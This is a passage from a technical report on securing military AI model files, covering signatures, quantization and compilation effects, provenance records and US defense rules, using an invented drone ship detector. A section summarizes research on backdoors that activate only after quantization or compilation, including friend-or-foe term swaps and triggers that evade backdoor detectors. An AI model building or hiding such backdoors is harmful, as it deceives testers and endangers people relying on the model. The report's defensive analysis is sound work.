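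The ship detector's weights take up 40 megabytes, so the size of the new signatures is not an obstacle. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature of the kind eMudhra's keys would make.

LMS and XMSS need more care because each private key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The signing device therefore has to keep an exact count of the keys it has used, and restoring the device from a backup may reset that count. An office that approves a few hundred models a year can manage this, but a training server that signs every checkpoint might be better off with ML-DSA-87.

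The model-signing tool does not yet fully support CNSA 2.0. Its documented hardware option is limited to elliptic curves, and its listed hash functions are SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, none of which CNSA 2.0 approves for general use. SHA-256 is still sound, but the suite requires a larger security margin. The OMS format could carry other signatures and digests, but a program buying drones in 2027 would have to add them to the tool or sign its manifests with something else. The program should also ensure that technicians can replace both the public key and the code that verifies signatures, because the drone may still be in service when the algorithm needs replacing.

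## When the fielded file differs from the tested file

The official's signature on version 7 covers the files that the test team ran, but the drone runs a compressed and compiled copy. If the drone checks its files against the signed manifest, it will reject that copy, so the program needs another basis for treating the copy as version 7.

### Three standards of sameness

People who call two files "the same model" may mean any of three things.

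| Standard | What has to match | How to check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Every bit of the file | Compare digests | Changes outside the file, such as in the software that runs it |
| Equal outputs within a tolerance | The scores for each recorded image, to within a set margin | Run both models on the same images | Differences on images that nobody recorded |
| Equal performance on the mission task | The share of ships found and the rate of false alarms | Repeat the acceptance test | Changes in which ships the model finds |

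Converting a model file can change what a drone reports even when the model's outputs before and after conversion match within a set tolerance. Suppose the drone ignores detections that score below 0.5, and a boat scores 0.51 before conversion and 0.49 afterwards. The conversion passes a check with a tolerance of 0.03, but the drone stops reporting the boat.

Equal performance is an even looser standard. Two detectors may each find 90 of the same 100 ships but miss a completely different 10, and so disagree about 20 ships.

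Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define sameness for image classifiers in a similar way. Their strictest definition requires two models to give the same scores for every possible input. A weaker one requires only the same label for every input. Since nobody can test every input, they add a practical version that requires the labels to match on a random sample.

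The ship detector's program could use each standard for a different job. Comparing bytes suits any step that should only copy a file. Comparing outputs suits a quick check on the drone. Only a performance test can show whether the converted model is good enough to approve.

### One weight through 8-bit conversion

Quantization replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*, using a scale *s*:

q = round(w / s), and the processor reads the weight back as s × q

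At a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12.34, which rounds to 12. The processor reads it back as 0.12, an error of 0.0034. Eight bits can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127, so at this scale the converter has to clip any weight above 1.27 or below −1.28. For all other weights, the error is at most half the scale, or 0.005.

Every weight between about 0.115 and 0.125 becomes 12, so nobody can recover the original weight from the converted file. The detector may behave almost exactly as before, but the file's digest changes completely. The official's signature still proves who approved the original file, but it doesn't cover the converted file on the drone.

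The converter usually also needs scales for the numbers that the network computes from each image. To choose them, an engineer runs a set of calibration images through the model and records the range of values at each step. A poor choice of images or method can produce scales that clip values the model needs.

### Compiling for the drone's processor

A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular processor. To save time, it merges steps and changes the order of the arithmetic. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler simplifies (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) ÷ √1 to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after each step, so their results can differ slightly.

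The order of additions matters for the same reason. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers on two types of hardware. They compared the outputs on 100 random images each time. The scores always differed, by less than a millionth, but every label matched. Compilation alone therefore fails the strictest standard, which requires identical scores, even when it changes no labels.

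Some compiled files do not exist until someone builds them on the final hardware. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) built the compiled files for its fruit detector directly on the small computer that would run them, instead of copying them from a larger machine. If each drone built its own file, the official could not sign it in advance. The program could instead build the file once on a reference drone, test and sign it there, and copy it to drones with identical hardware and software.

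### How much accuracy conversion costs

In many cases, published measurements support engineers' common assumption that converting a model doesn't change its behavior, but they don't support it for the model most like the invented ship detector.

In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) took a model that detects ships in satellite images and converted it to 8 bits. On 1,596 test vessels, misses rose from 267 to 394, while false alarms fell from 236 to 198. (Vessels that straddled two image tiles counted more than once.) The converted model gave lower scores than the original to three quarters of the vessels that both models found.

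Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 cut the share of missed vessels from 24% to 17%, close to the original model's 16%, but produced more false alarms. For the invented drone, such an adjustment would also change the configuration file, which has its own line in the manifest.

Other models performed almost the same after conversion. A radar ship detector in *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification* (2025) ran in 8 bits with no loss of accuracy. In *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026), conversion changed the main score by 0.0006, less than the 0.0022 variation between training runs.

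Conversion can also make a model much less accurate without producing an error message. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a drone's person detector whose average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, was 0.702 before conversion. After conversion to 8 bits, it scored 0.694 with careful calibration but only 0.361 with the software library's default calibration, which clipped the rare large values that the network needed to draw large boxes.

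The accuracy of one bird classifier in *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) fell from about 0.88 to 0.153. An 8-bit waste detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) detected nothing, and the researchers did not find the cause.

Software bugs, as well as rounding, can make a converted model perform worse. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues (2026) found that a building-damage detector lost only 0.31 percentage points when run in 8 bits. A more complex version lost 3.24 points in 16 bits, even though rounding errors are much smaller at that precision. They attributed the larger loss to a bug in the converted program.

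Engineers can often recover accuracy lost to rounding by retraining the model while simulating the rounding. In *TinyIceNet* (2026), a sea-ice model retrained this way slightly outperformed the original. But retraining changes the weights, so the old test results do not apply to the new model.

### Models that turn bad when compressed

An attacker can build a model that behaves well before compression and badly afterwards. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with language models that write code. In tests for certain security flaws, one altered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the unaltered model. After 8-bit compression, the altered model did so only 2.8% of the time. The person compressing the model used standard software and needed no bad intent.

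The attack is possible because many different full-precision models round to the same compressed one. In the earlier example, any weight from about 0.115 to 0.125 rounds to 12. Across millions of weights, an attacker has enough freedom to make the full-precision model look good without changing the harmful compressed version.

More complicated rounding does not prevent this. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got similar results with nine of the compressed number formats commonly used in GGUF files. The problem also extends beyond language models. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), a study of how to remove such behavior, cites earlier attacks in which rounding caused targeted misclassifications.

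Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tried the attack on models that translate tactical messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models swapped none of the friend-or-foe terms in the test. After 4-bit conversion, one swapped 85%, turning "enemy" into "ally" and the reverse. Its score on a standard measure of translation quality fell only from 33.4 to 31.3.

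These results show that the attack is feasible, but not how common it is. The messages were synthetic, each experiment ran only once, and the models were fairly small. The attack is also less effective when the attacker doesn't anticipate the conversion method, but changing the method without warning is an unreliable defense. When Dardini and colleagues designed the attack for 8-bit conversion but used the 4-bit method instead, the share of swapped terms fell from 86% to about 5% in one model, but only from 84% to 46% in another.

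For the ship detector, the likely attacker would be the contractor or whoever supplied the base model, because the flaw has to be in the weights before the official approves them. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the exact converted files would have exposed the behavior in all their experiments.

Testing is less effective if the converted model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. Chen and colleagues built six models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models. On ordinary images, the compiled models gave the same labels as the originals, so they would have passed an acceptance test that didn't include the trigger.

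Compilation can also change a model's answers unintentionally. If the model's top two scores are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse them. Chen and colleagues searched for inputs that cause such reversals in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found them for 31. They had to search for these inputs deliberately, so the result does not show how often ordinary images are affected.

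### Test it, rebuild it or record it

The most direct remedy is to test and sign the converted file. The test then covers unintentional conversion errors and any behavior that compression reveals on the test images. CoSAI advises producers to create a new signature whenever they retrain, fine-tune or quantize a model. The drawback is the extra testing, since a team whose detector runs on three kinds of processor has three files to test for every version.

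A second team could also rebuild the converted file from the signed original on a separate machine, using the same converter, settings and calibration images, and compare digests. Simple rounding gives the same numbers every time, so the files should match unless the converter adds something like a timestamp. An attacker who altered the weights on one machine would have to make the same change on the other to avoid detection.

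Compiled files are harder to rebuild exactly. Some compilers time several ways to run each operation and keep the fastest, so two builds of the same model may differ even if nobody tampered with either. If the converter only rounds the weights, the team can instead check that each rounded weight, once converted back, is within half a scale step of the original. This check doesn't work if the compiler has merged weights from neighboring operations.

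Rebuilding does not help against a model designed to become harmful when compressed. The conversion itself activates the behavior, so both teams would produce the same harmful file even if neither tampered with it.

The program can also keep a signed provenance record of each conversion, with digests of the input and output files. This takes little effort and helps investigators, but it cannot show that the converted model works. For the ship detector, testing the converted file should come first, with rebuilding and records as protection against tampering on the conversion machine.

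### in-toto statements as a chain of records

A provenance record is useful only if it identifies exact files. The in-toto format, which OMS uses for its manifest, does this. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement contains the name and digest of one or more files, the type of claim, and the claim itself, such as a description of a training run or a test score. A fourth field gives the version of the statement format.

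For version 7, the records might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

| Record | Signer | Inputs | File it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Contractor's training platform | Base model `27bd…`, ship images `e5a0…` | Original weights `9c41…` |
| Conversion | Conversion service | Original weights `9c41…`, calibration images `c813…` | Converted model `71ce…` |
| Test score | Test team | Held-out images `04fa…` | Converted model `71ce…` |
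| Approval | Official | Test record `d62b…` | Converted model `71ce…` |

Anyone with the records can follow the digests from one row to the next. If the test record contained `9c41…` instead of `71ce…`, the team would have tested the unconverted file, and the installer could refuse the model. A server at the depot could check the whole chain and sign a short statement that it passed, so the drone does not need to carry every record.

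### SLSA levels applied to models

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for judging how far to trust a record of how software was built. Google (2023) argued that model training can count as a "build" too, because it turns inputs into an artifact. Conversion fits the same description. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Ship detector's conversion | Remaining weakness |
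|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An engineer converts the model on a laptop and keeps no record | No evidence of what happened |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | A script writes down the inputs and settings | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | A shared conversion service signs it | An attack on the service may still be easy |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Each conversion gets a fresh machine that cannot reach the key | Flaws in the platform, harmful inputs |

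Moving from level 2 to level 3 matters if the conversion service loads pickle files, because code in a pickle file might steal the signing key and forge records for other models. Level 3 should prevent this, but the code could still alter the weights of the model in that file, and the service would then sign an accurate record of how it produced the altered file.

According to SLSA, forging a level 3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond the capabilities of most adversaries, but a defense program may face adversaries who can do it. The levels also do not cover the quality of the training data, so a contractor could train a backdoored detector on a level 3 platform. SLSA recommends a format for its records but does not require it, so the program should specify a format in its contracts.

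Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), researchers at Intel Labs, designed a prototype system called Atlas that collects records from training through deployment. It uses trusted hardware, such as a processor that can sign a report of the software it is running, so that readers of the records depend less on the honesty of the platform's administrator.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials lists the data, models and software used to build an AI system. For the ship detector, it would include the base model, the image collections, the training library, the converter and the software that runs the model on the drone.

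Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a software inventory, which lists what an artifact contains, from signed provenance, which also covers how it was made. They add that AI systems have a new kind of dependency, the datasets used in training. If someone finds mislabeled patrol boats in a public image collection, a program with bills of materials can search them for every detector trained on that collection. Without them, engineers would have to rely on memory and old scripts.

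A bill of materials can reveal a substituted model only if it contains the model's digest and the drone checks its model file against that digest. The bill may also be incomplete. A contractor who does not know what images a public base model was trained on can list only the base model's name and digest.

### Why repeated training rarely gives the same bytes

In a reproducible build, different people build a program from the same source and get identical bytes, so they can detect a compromised build machine by comparing results. Under SLSA, a later reproducible build is one way to produce a trustworthy record.

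Training a model twice usually produces two different files, because the weights start at random values and the training images appear in random order, often randomly cropped or flipped. Engineers can repeat these choices by saving and reusing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates them.

Small differences can remain even with the same seed. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order may vary from run to run. A different order can give a different result, as in the example with 100,000,000. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny difference can spread to nearly every weight. A new processor or library version can have the same effect. Some libraries have settings that force a fixed order, but these can slow training and generally work only if the hardware and software stay the same.

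If the ship detector's training is not reproducible, a second team cannot confirm the contractor's weights by comparing digests. It could train its own detector and compare performance, but that would cost as much as the original training, and a backdoored model could score as well as a clean one. The program therefore has to rely more on the security of the training platform and its records. Conversion is easier to repeat, so the program can still require a repeated conversion to produce a byte-identical file.

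### A model retrained in the field

If a crew retrains version 7 on the drone's own video from a new harbor, the digest will no longer match the tested file's, and the outputs should differ because retraining is meant to change them. Only a new performance test can show whether the model has improved, but the crew may have few labeled images to test it on.

OpenSSF describes continuous training as automated retraining, validation and redeployment when new data arrives. Automating this on a drone would remove the official from the process and let an opponent influence the model by choosing what to sail past the camera, especially if the drone labels its own images.

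The simplest rule is to treat the retrained model as version 8 and send it back for testing. If the mission cannot wait, the program could authorize a local officer to approve retrained models for a short period and a limited area. The retrained model would first have to pass a test on a fixed set of old images, to check that it can still recognize ships from other harbors. The drone would keep version 7 as a fallback.

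### An adapter on a signed base model

An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a program adds to a model's weights. It lets a team specialize a large model without storing another full copy. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a common type of adapter stores two narrow grids of 8,000 numbers each. The program multiplies the grids together to get an adjustment for each of the layer's 1,000,000 weights, so the adapter stores only 1.6% as many numbers as the layer.

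Adding an adapter does not change the base model's file, so the file's signature remains valid. An installer that checks only that signature will accept the base model with any adapter, including one that makes a detector ignore patrol boats. Signing the adapter separately is not enough, because the test team may never have tried that adapter with that base model.

The official should approve the combination, with one manifest that lists both files and how strongly to apply the adapter. If the drone can load several adapters at once, the team has to test each permitted combination. Five adapters that can each be on or off make 32 combinations.

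### A new runtime under an unchanged model

The runtime library is the software that loads the model and does its arithmetic. If technicians update it, the drone may produce different outputs even though every model file still matches its digest. The new version might merge steps differently, which usually has little effect, or resize images differently, which could cause the detector to miss small boats.

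Freezing the library would keep the outputs stable but leave known security flaws in place, including errors in the code that reads model files. The program could instead approve the model together with a particular runtime version and list the digests of both. After each update, technicians would rerun the model on the recorded images and compare the scores. If the scores stayed within the tolerance, the official could sign the new combination without another full acceptance test. If they did not, the model would go back to the test team, even though its file had not changed.

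## What defense rules require and what is known of practice

US defense rules cover computer systems in detail but are much vaguer about model files. Most guidance on how to store, sign or replace a model is optional for program offices. The binding documents mainly require the department to authorize its systems, keep evidence about its software and write further policy.

Acts of Congress bind the Department of Defense (DoD), and the department's instructions bind the military services and defense agencies. Contractors have to follow these rules only where a contract or procurement regulation requires it. Recent documents call the department the Department of War (DoW), the name the Trump administration prefers.

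### The Tailoring Guide

The most detailed public document is the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), whose second version was issued in July 2025. It consists of guidance and best practices, and each organization decides which measures are appropriate and feasible for its system. Most of its firm requirements come from other documents, chiefly DoD Instruction 8510.01, which governs how the department manages security risk.

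Under that instruction, every system needs a valid authorization to operate (ATO) before it begins operating. An ATO is a formal decision by a senior official, called the authorizing official, that the system's security risk is acceptable. The official bases this decision on a package of evidence, such as test results, scan results and a list of unresolved weaknesses.

The guide treats an AI system as two parts. The infrastructure layer is the hardware and software that hosts the model, and it needs an ATO. The model needs only a shorter process called Assess Only, and the results go into the host's package. Likewise, a weapon system goes through the full authorization process, and the model inside it gets an assessment. For the ship detector, the drone would need an ATO, and version 7 would need a file of evidence.

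That file would cover where the model came from, how the contractor trained it, what scanners and testers found, and what has changed since the last version. It should also include a software bill of materials. The guide does not list a digest of the model's files among this evidence, so the package could describe version 7 in detail without identifying its exact bytes.

The guide has only one sentence on registries, which says that models should be in a secure catalog or repository where people can find them, use them on other missions or fine-tune them for new tasks. It does not discuss who may change a stored model, how aliases should work, or which file formats to allow.

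### Adding a model without a new authorization

Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization. The cybersecurity team still has to check that the model does not bring unacceptable risk, and it should run vulnerability and code scans each time. The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether a new authorization is needed, and a change in the system's risk should lead to one.

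Speed is the main argument for this rule. If the drone's ATO lasts three years and the contractor retrains the detector every month, the program would field 36 models under one authorization. If each model needed a new authorization that took two months, it would be out of date before it reached the drone, and requests would arrive faster than the official could process them.

The rule also makes technical sense for some updates. If version 8 is a safetensors file that the same program loads under the same account, it has no more access to the drone than version 7 had. The drone's passwords, network connections and monitoring have not changed, so the official would learn little from reviewing them again.

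Defense organizations also practice reciprocity, accepting one another's security evidence instead of repeating the work. If the Navy has assessed the ship detector, the Coast Guard can review the Navy's evidence and decide whether the detector fits its own mission. DoD warns that failing to share such evidence would hold back wide adoption of AI.

The argument against the rule is that a substitute detector can change how a weapon behaves, for example by overlooking patrol boats, without opening a network port or adding a software library. A cybersecurity team looking for new vulnerabilities might therefore find none. Under the guide, authorizing officials should take performance figures into account but are not responsible for model performance. The test team is responsible for it, but replacing the model after the test does not prompt the team to retest. A model can therefore be substituted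 without either group being asked to make a decision.

The rule also depends on someone declaring a new model. When the engineer in the earlier example moved the "approved" alias to version 8 and forgot to move it back, she did not submit evidence or request an assessment, so the drone's package would still describe version 7.

A program could keep the rule and solve most of this problem by listing the digest of each model's signed manifest in the package. The drone would then load only models on the official's list, and routine updates would need only an assessment and a new entry. Requiring a full authorization for every model would not solve the problem, because an undeclared swap would bypass that process too.

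The official could also settle in advance which changes must come back for a decision. A new supplier, a file format that can run code, or a new use such as selecting targets would be sensible choices. This would be consistent with the guide, which advises teams to agree with the authorizing official on what each checkpoint must establish before a model moves to the next stage, and acknowledges that no single set of criteria suits every system.

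### The control tables in Appendix B

The guide's Appendix B lists security controls, which are numbered measures from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog. Separate tables cover design, development, deployment and monitoring, with one column for the infrastructure layer and another for models.

SI-7, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, is the most relevant control for a substituted model. It calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes. The development table lists SI-7 and eight additions to it, but the deployment table lists none of them.

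| Control | Purpose | Development table | Deployment table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Detect unauthorized changes | Host and model | Not listed |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | Host only | Not listed |
| SI-7(15) | Use cryptography to authenticate code before installation | Model only | Not listed |
| CM-3 | Control changes through a set process | Host and model | Not listed |
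| CM-5 | Limit who can make changes | Host and model | Host and model |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to approve a change | Host and model | Not listed |
| SC-8 | Protect data in transit | Host and model | Not listed |
| SI-2(6) | Remove old versions after an update | Model only | Model only |
| SI-3 | Protect against malicious code | Not listed | Host and model |

A team that followed the tables literally would authenticate version 7 before installing it, but would find no reason in them to check the drone's copy a week later. The team would also plan for two-person approval while building the model, but could drop it once the model was in service, even though moving an alias then can change what every drone installs.

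The gap is probably smaller in practice. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point, and DoD systems must also meet a standard baseline of controls. NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems include SI-7. The deployment table also lists eroding a model's integrity as a threat. The omission of SI-7 therefore looks more like an oversight than a decision that fielded models need no integrity checks. It still matters if an overworked office uses the table as its checklist.

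Some of the listed controls would help with problems that the guide does not spell out. SI-2(6) would remove the withdrawn version 5 from the drone, making an accidental return to it less likely, though an attacker could bring a copy back. SC-18(4) is meant to prevent automatic execution of mobile code, which usually means code that arrives from elsewhere and runs without being deliberately installed. An authorizing official could reasonably read that as grounds to refuse pickle files.

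### The 2026 software instruction

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or Instruction 8430.01, took effect on September 8, 2026. Unlike the Tailoring Guide, it binds the military services and defense agencies, though they can apply for exceptions.

All software on the department's networks and systems must now have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. Components must use an automated build process that protects software from tampering during creation and distribution. The process must also produce a provenance record and a chain of custody that others can verify cryptographically. In practice, these are signed statements much like the in-toto records for version 7.

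It is arguable whether the instruction covers a model's weights. It defines covered software as any software, "including firmware, operating systems, applications, and cloud-based services", but does not mention models. A pickle file is a program, so it clearly fits the definition, as does the ship detector's preprocessing code. A contractor could argue that a safetensors file is data, because it holds only numbers. The cautious reading is that weights count as software, because they determine what the software does. On that reading, the instruction comes closer than any other public US defense rule to requiring signed models.

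The details are hard for outsiders to check because the department's chief information officer sets the evidence formats on an internal website, the Cybersecurity Knowledge Service, and parts of it are open only to people with a defense smart card.

The instruction also excludes software developed with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Many military AI projects begin as prototypes. If the ship detector began as one, the contractor could have trained versions 1 to 6 without keeping provenance records, and version 7 might inherit weights whose history nobody can reconstruct.

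Other parts of the instruction explicitly cover AI. For each capability that uses AI, a service must set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them during operation. These checks would help expose a substituted model that performs plainly worse, but they would do little against a backdoor.

Two further provisions concern AI tools used to develop software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This requirement is part of a set of rules on AI-assisted programming, so it would cover a coding assistant that helped write the drone's camera software, but not clearly the ship detector itself. AI tools for developing the department's proprietary software must also meet the requirements in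 the Tailoring Guide, which is therefore compulsory for the coding assistant but remains advisory for the detector.

The instruction also speeds up the sharing of evidence by requiring authorizing officials to accept standard evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating assessments. But if malicious code on a test server has falsified version 7's score, every organization that reuses the record will rely on the false score.

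### What Congress has ordered

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its cyberspace title includes a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and two of the act's sections deal directly with model security.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address "model serialization attacks" and "model tampering", which correspond closely to malicious model files and substituted models, respectively. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from unauthorized manipulation.

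The department had 180 days to develop and implement the policy, until June 16, 2026. A report to Congress on current practices and gaps was due by August 31. In August, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon. Public sources do not make clear whether the department met either deadline. If the report exists and Congress releases it, it could answer many open questions about defense registries.

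U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires and then to change procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The section defines AI technology to include model weights, source code and training data, which avoids the uncertainty in the software instruction. It also covers contractors that store or host a model, so a company running a registry for the Navy would be covered even if another company had trained the detector.

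The framework must address insider threats, supply-chain risks and tampering. It must give priority to the most capable AI systems, on the assumption that they attract the most capable attackers. A ship detector with 10 million weights is not among the most capable systems, although an opponent's navy might be more interested in it than in a large language model. The law also requires security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could do, which a program could cite to argue for strong protection of small models in weapons.

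Section 1513 requires a progress report within 180 days but sets no date for finishing the framework. It also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The framework is also supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's program for checking that contractors protect defense information, but that program is changing. According to the Washington Examiner, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase on July 13, 2026, about four months before it was due to begin. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported in September that officials were still reviewing comments from contractors. Rules for model weights that depend on CMMC may therefore be delayed.

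Proposals for fiscal 2027 would add to these duties. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the program covered substituted or malicious models, it could produce the first official count of them in defense. The print also proposes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, in a section numbered 1512 that is unrelated to the 2026 section 1512. Congress was still working on the annual defense bill in early December 2026.

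A separate bipartisan Senate bill, also not law, would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It concerns commercial frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) that the department already uses.

### Advice from eight nations

The clearest official advice on model files is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which Australia's cybersecurity agency released in October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The NSA posted it in March 2026. The guidance is for any organization that builds or buys AI, and it does not bind defense programs.

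The agencies advise organizations to use formats that hold only weights, store an unchangeable graph or cannot execute code, and to turn on safe-loading settings. They recommend these methods wherever possible, saying they rarely have significant downsides. That is a little optimistic for existing object detectors, which restricted loaders often reject, but it is fair for new models, whose developers can choose the format from the start.

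The agencies recommend using checksums, hashes and digital signatures to check a model's integrity. They caution that these methods confirm only that a file matches the one its source published, and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

The eight-nation guidance is more specific about registries than the Tailoring Guide. Under it, an organization should keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved, and should verify and test each new version before using it. The drone needs such a list, but the guidance does not cover who may edit it or how removals should reach a disconnected device.

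The agencies also recommend comparing a model's performance with earlier results, but note that the comparison is worthless if someone has corrupted the reference data. The same caution applies to the ship detector's recorded outputs.

The guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model because this can break up malware hidden in its weights. Compression can also bring out harmful behavior, so a program that compresses version 7 for this reason should do so before the acceptance test. The guidance also suggests that users rebuild a model from its components and verify it with a checksum, but this is difficult because repeated training rarely produces the same bytes.

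An earlier document from the NSA and partner agencies, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), covers some of the same ground, and the 2025 guidance lists it as further reading. The 2024 document advises organizations to inspect imported models in a secure development area before using them and to confirm each artifact's origin and integrity with signatures and checksums. It goes further on storage, recommending that organizations keep hashes of each model release and consider storing them in a secure vault or a hardware security module. This would solve the problem of keeping a digest beside the file it is supposed to protect.

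| Document | Force | File formats | Signing and integrity | Registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring Guide, DoD | Guidance | None named | Integrity checks, mainly during development | Models should be in a secure catalog or repository |
| Instruction 8430.01, DoW | Binding on the department | No model formats named | Verifiable chain of custody for software | Shared software repositories need security authorization |
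| Section 1512, U.S. Congress | Law that orders a policy | Policy must address serialization attacks | Policy must address model tampering | Not mentioned |
| Section 1513, U.S. Congress | Law that orders a framework and new contract rules | Not mentioned | Framework must address tampering | Covers contractors that store or host models |
| Eight-nation guidance | Advice | Non-executable or weights-only | Checksums, hashes and signatures | Keep a registry of approved versions |
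| NSA and partners (2024) | Advice | Inspect imported models before use | Signatures, checksums and protected hashes | Keep models under version control with limited access |

None of these documents explicitly requires a program to ban pickle or sign a model's manifest. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules specify which signature algorithms a weapon may use, but do not require anyone to sign a model.

### What is public about real programs

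The Army's Project Linchpin, which supplies AI models to other Army programs, shows how hard it can be to turn advice into a contract requirement. In 2023, officials considered asking its vendors for AI bills of materials, but some companies objected that so much detail could reveal trade secrets. By 2024, officials were leaning toward a shorter summary of each model, which they compared to a baseball card.

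The companies' concern is understandable for training data and methods, which a competitor could copy, but it does not apply to a digest, because nobody can work out a model's weights from 64 characters. Unlike a card with only a name, a purpose and an accuracy figure, a summary card that included each file's digest would let a unit in the field check that it had received the right model, while still protecting the vendor's secrets.

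Project AMMO is the Navy's five-vendor pipeline for detecting underwater targets. Public accounts focus on how fast it updates models and do not appear to cover who can approve a retrained model, whether the underwater drones verify a signature, or what happens to the old version. The Navy may have good answers to these questions but not want to publish them.

Those answers are important because several vendors supply the models and update them often. If five companies each have one automated account that can write to the pipeline, an attacker has five sets of credentials to try. Updates every few days also leave people little time to notice that the wrong version has gone out, so the check on the device has to be automatic.

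Sharing models between allies also complicates signing. Australia, Britain and the United States held a joint trial of AI on drones and ground vehicles in England in April 2023. The British government reported that the partners retrained models during flight and exchanged them. A drone that accepts only one country's signing key would reject a partner's model. If every drone accepts all three countries' keys for every purpose, anyone who steals one key can approve a model for all three forces. The partners could limit each key to particular models and missions, but no public account seems to describe how they handled this.

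No public source appears to give the settings of a working military registry, such as its permissions and allowed formats, or the share of its models that are signed. The measurements from public hubs cannot substitute for this information.

### What cyber testers could examine

Cyber tests can show whether security controls work, which policy documents cannot do. US weapon programs generally undergo two types of operational cyber test. In a cooperative assessment, the program gives testers access and documents so that they can find as many weaknesses as possible. In an adversarial assessment, a team imitates an attacker and tries to affect the mission.

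The September 2026 instruction requires software development efforts to undergo continuous or periodic adversarial testing, with a scope that includes automated pipelines, source code repositories and running applications. It does not name model registries, but testers have good grounds for including them because a registry is part of the pipeline that delivers the model.

An authorization to operate (ATO) applies to a system with a defined boundary, and that boundary could keep testers from examining the model registry, which may belong to a contractor or to a shared platform with its own authorization. For example, a team with permission to test only a drone could examine how it loads a model but not who can replace the model file in storage. The test plan therefore has to name the registry, the file store and the machine that converts the models, and the program needs their owners' consent.

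Testers do not need a dangerous model. They could add a blank line to the end of version 7's label list, which changes the file's digest without changing what the drone reports, and then see how far the altered copy gets. On a drone at the depot, the tests might include these:

| Test | Result the program should want |
|---|---|
| Use another project's ordinary account to overwrite version 7's files | The registry refuses and raises an alert |
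| Use the training job's account to move the "approved" alias | The registry refuses |
| Alter the label list with a storage administrator's account | The drone refuses the model |
| Offer the drone version 5 with its genuine signature | The drone refuses it as withdrawn |
| Put the altered copy on the drive for a disconnected network | The receiving computer refuses it |
| Move the alias with an authorized account, without notice | Someone notices and asks why |

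The last test measures people as well as software. If the team moves the alias on Monday and nobody questions the change until Thursday, drones may install the wrong model for three days. Testers should record that delay and the number of accounts that could have made the change.

They should also compare the digest of the model on each fielded drone with that of the approved version. If one of 50 drones has the wrong model, a random check of 10 has only a 20% chance of including it. Hashing a 40-megabyte file takes about a second, so it is easier to check all the drones.

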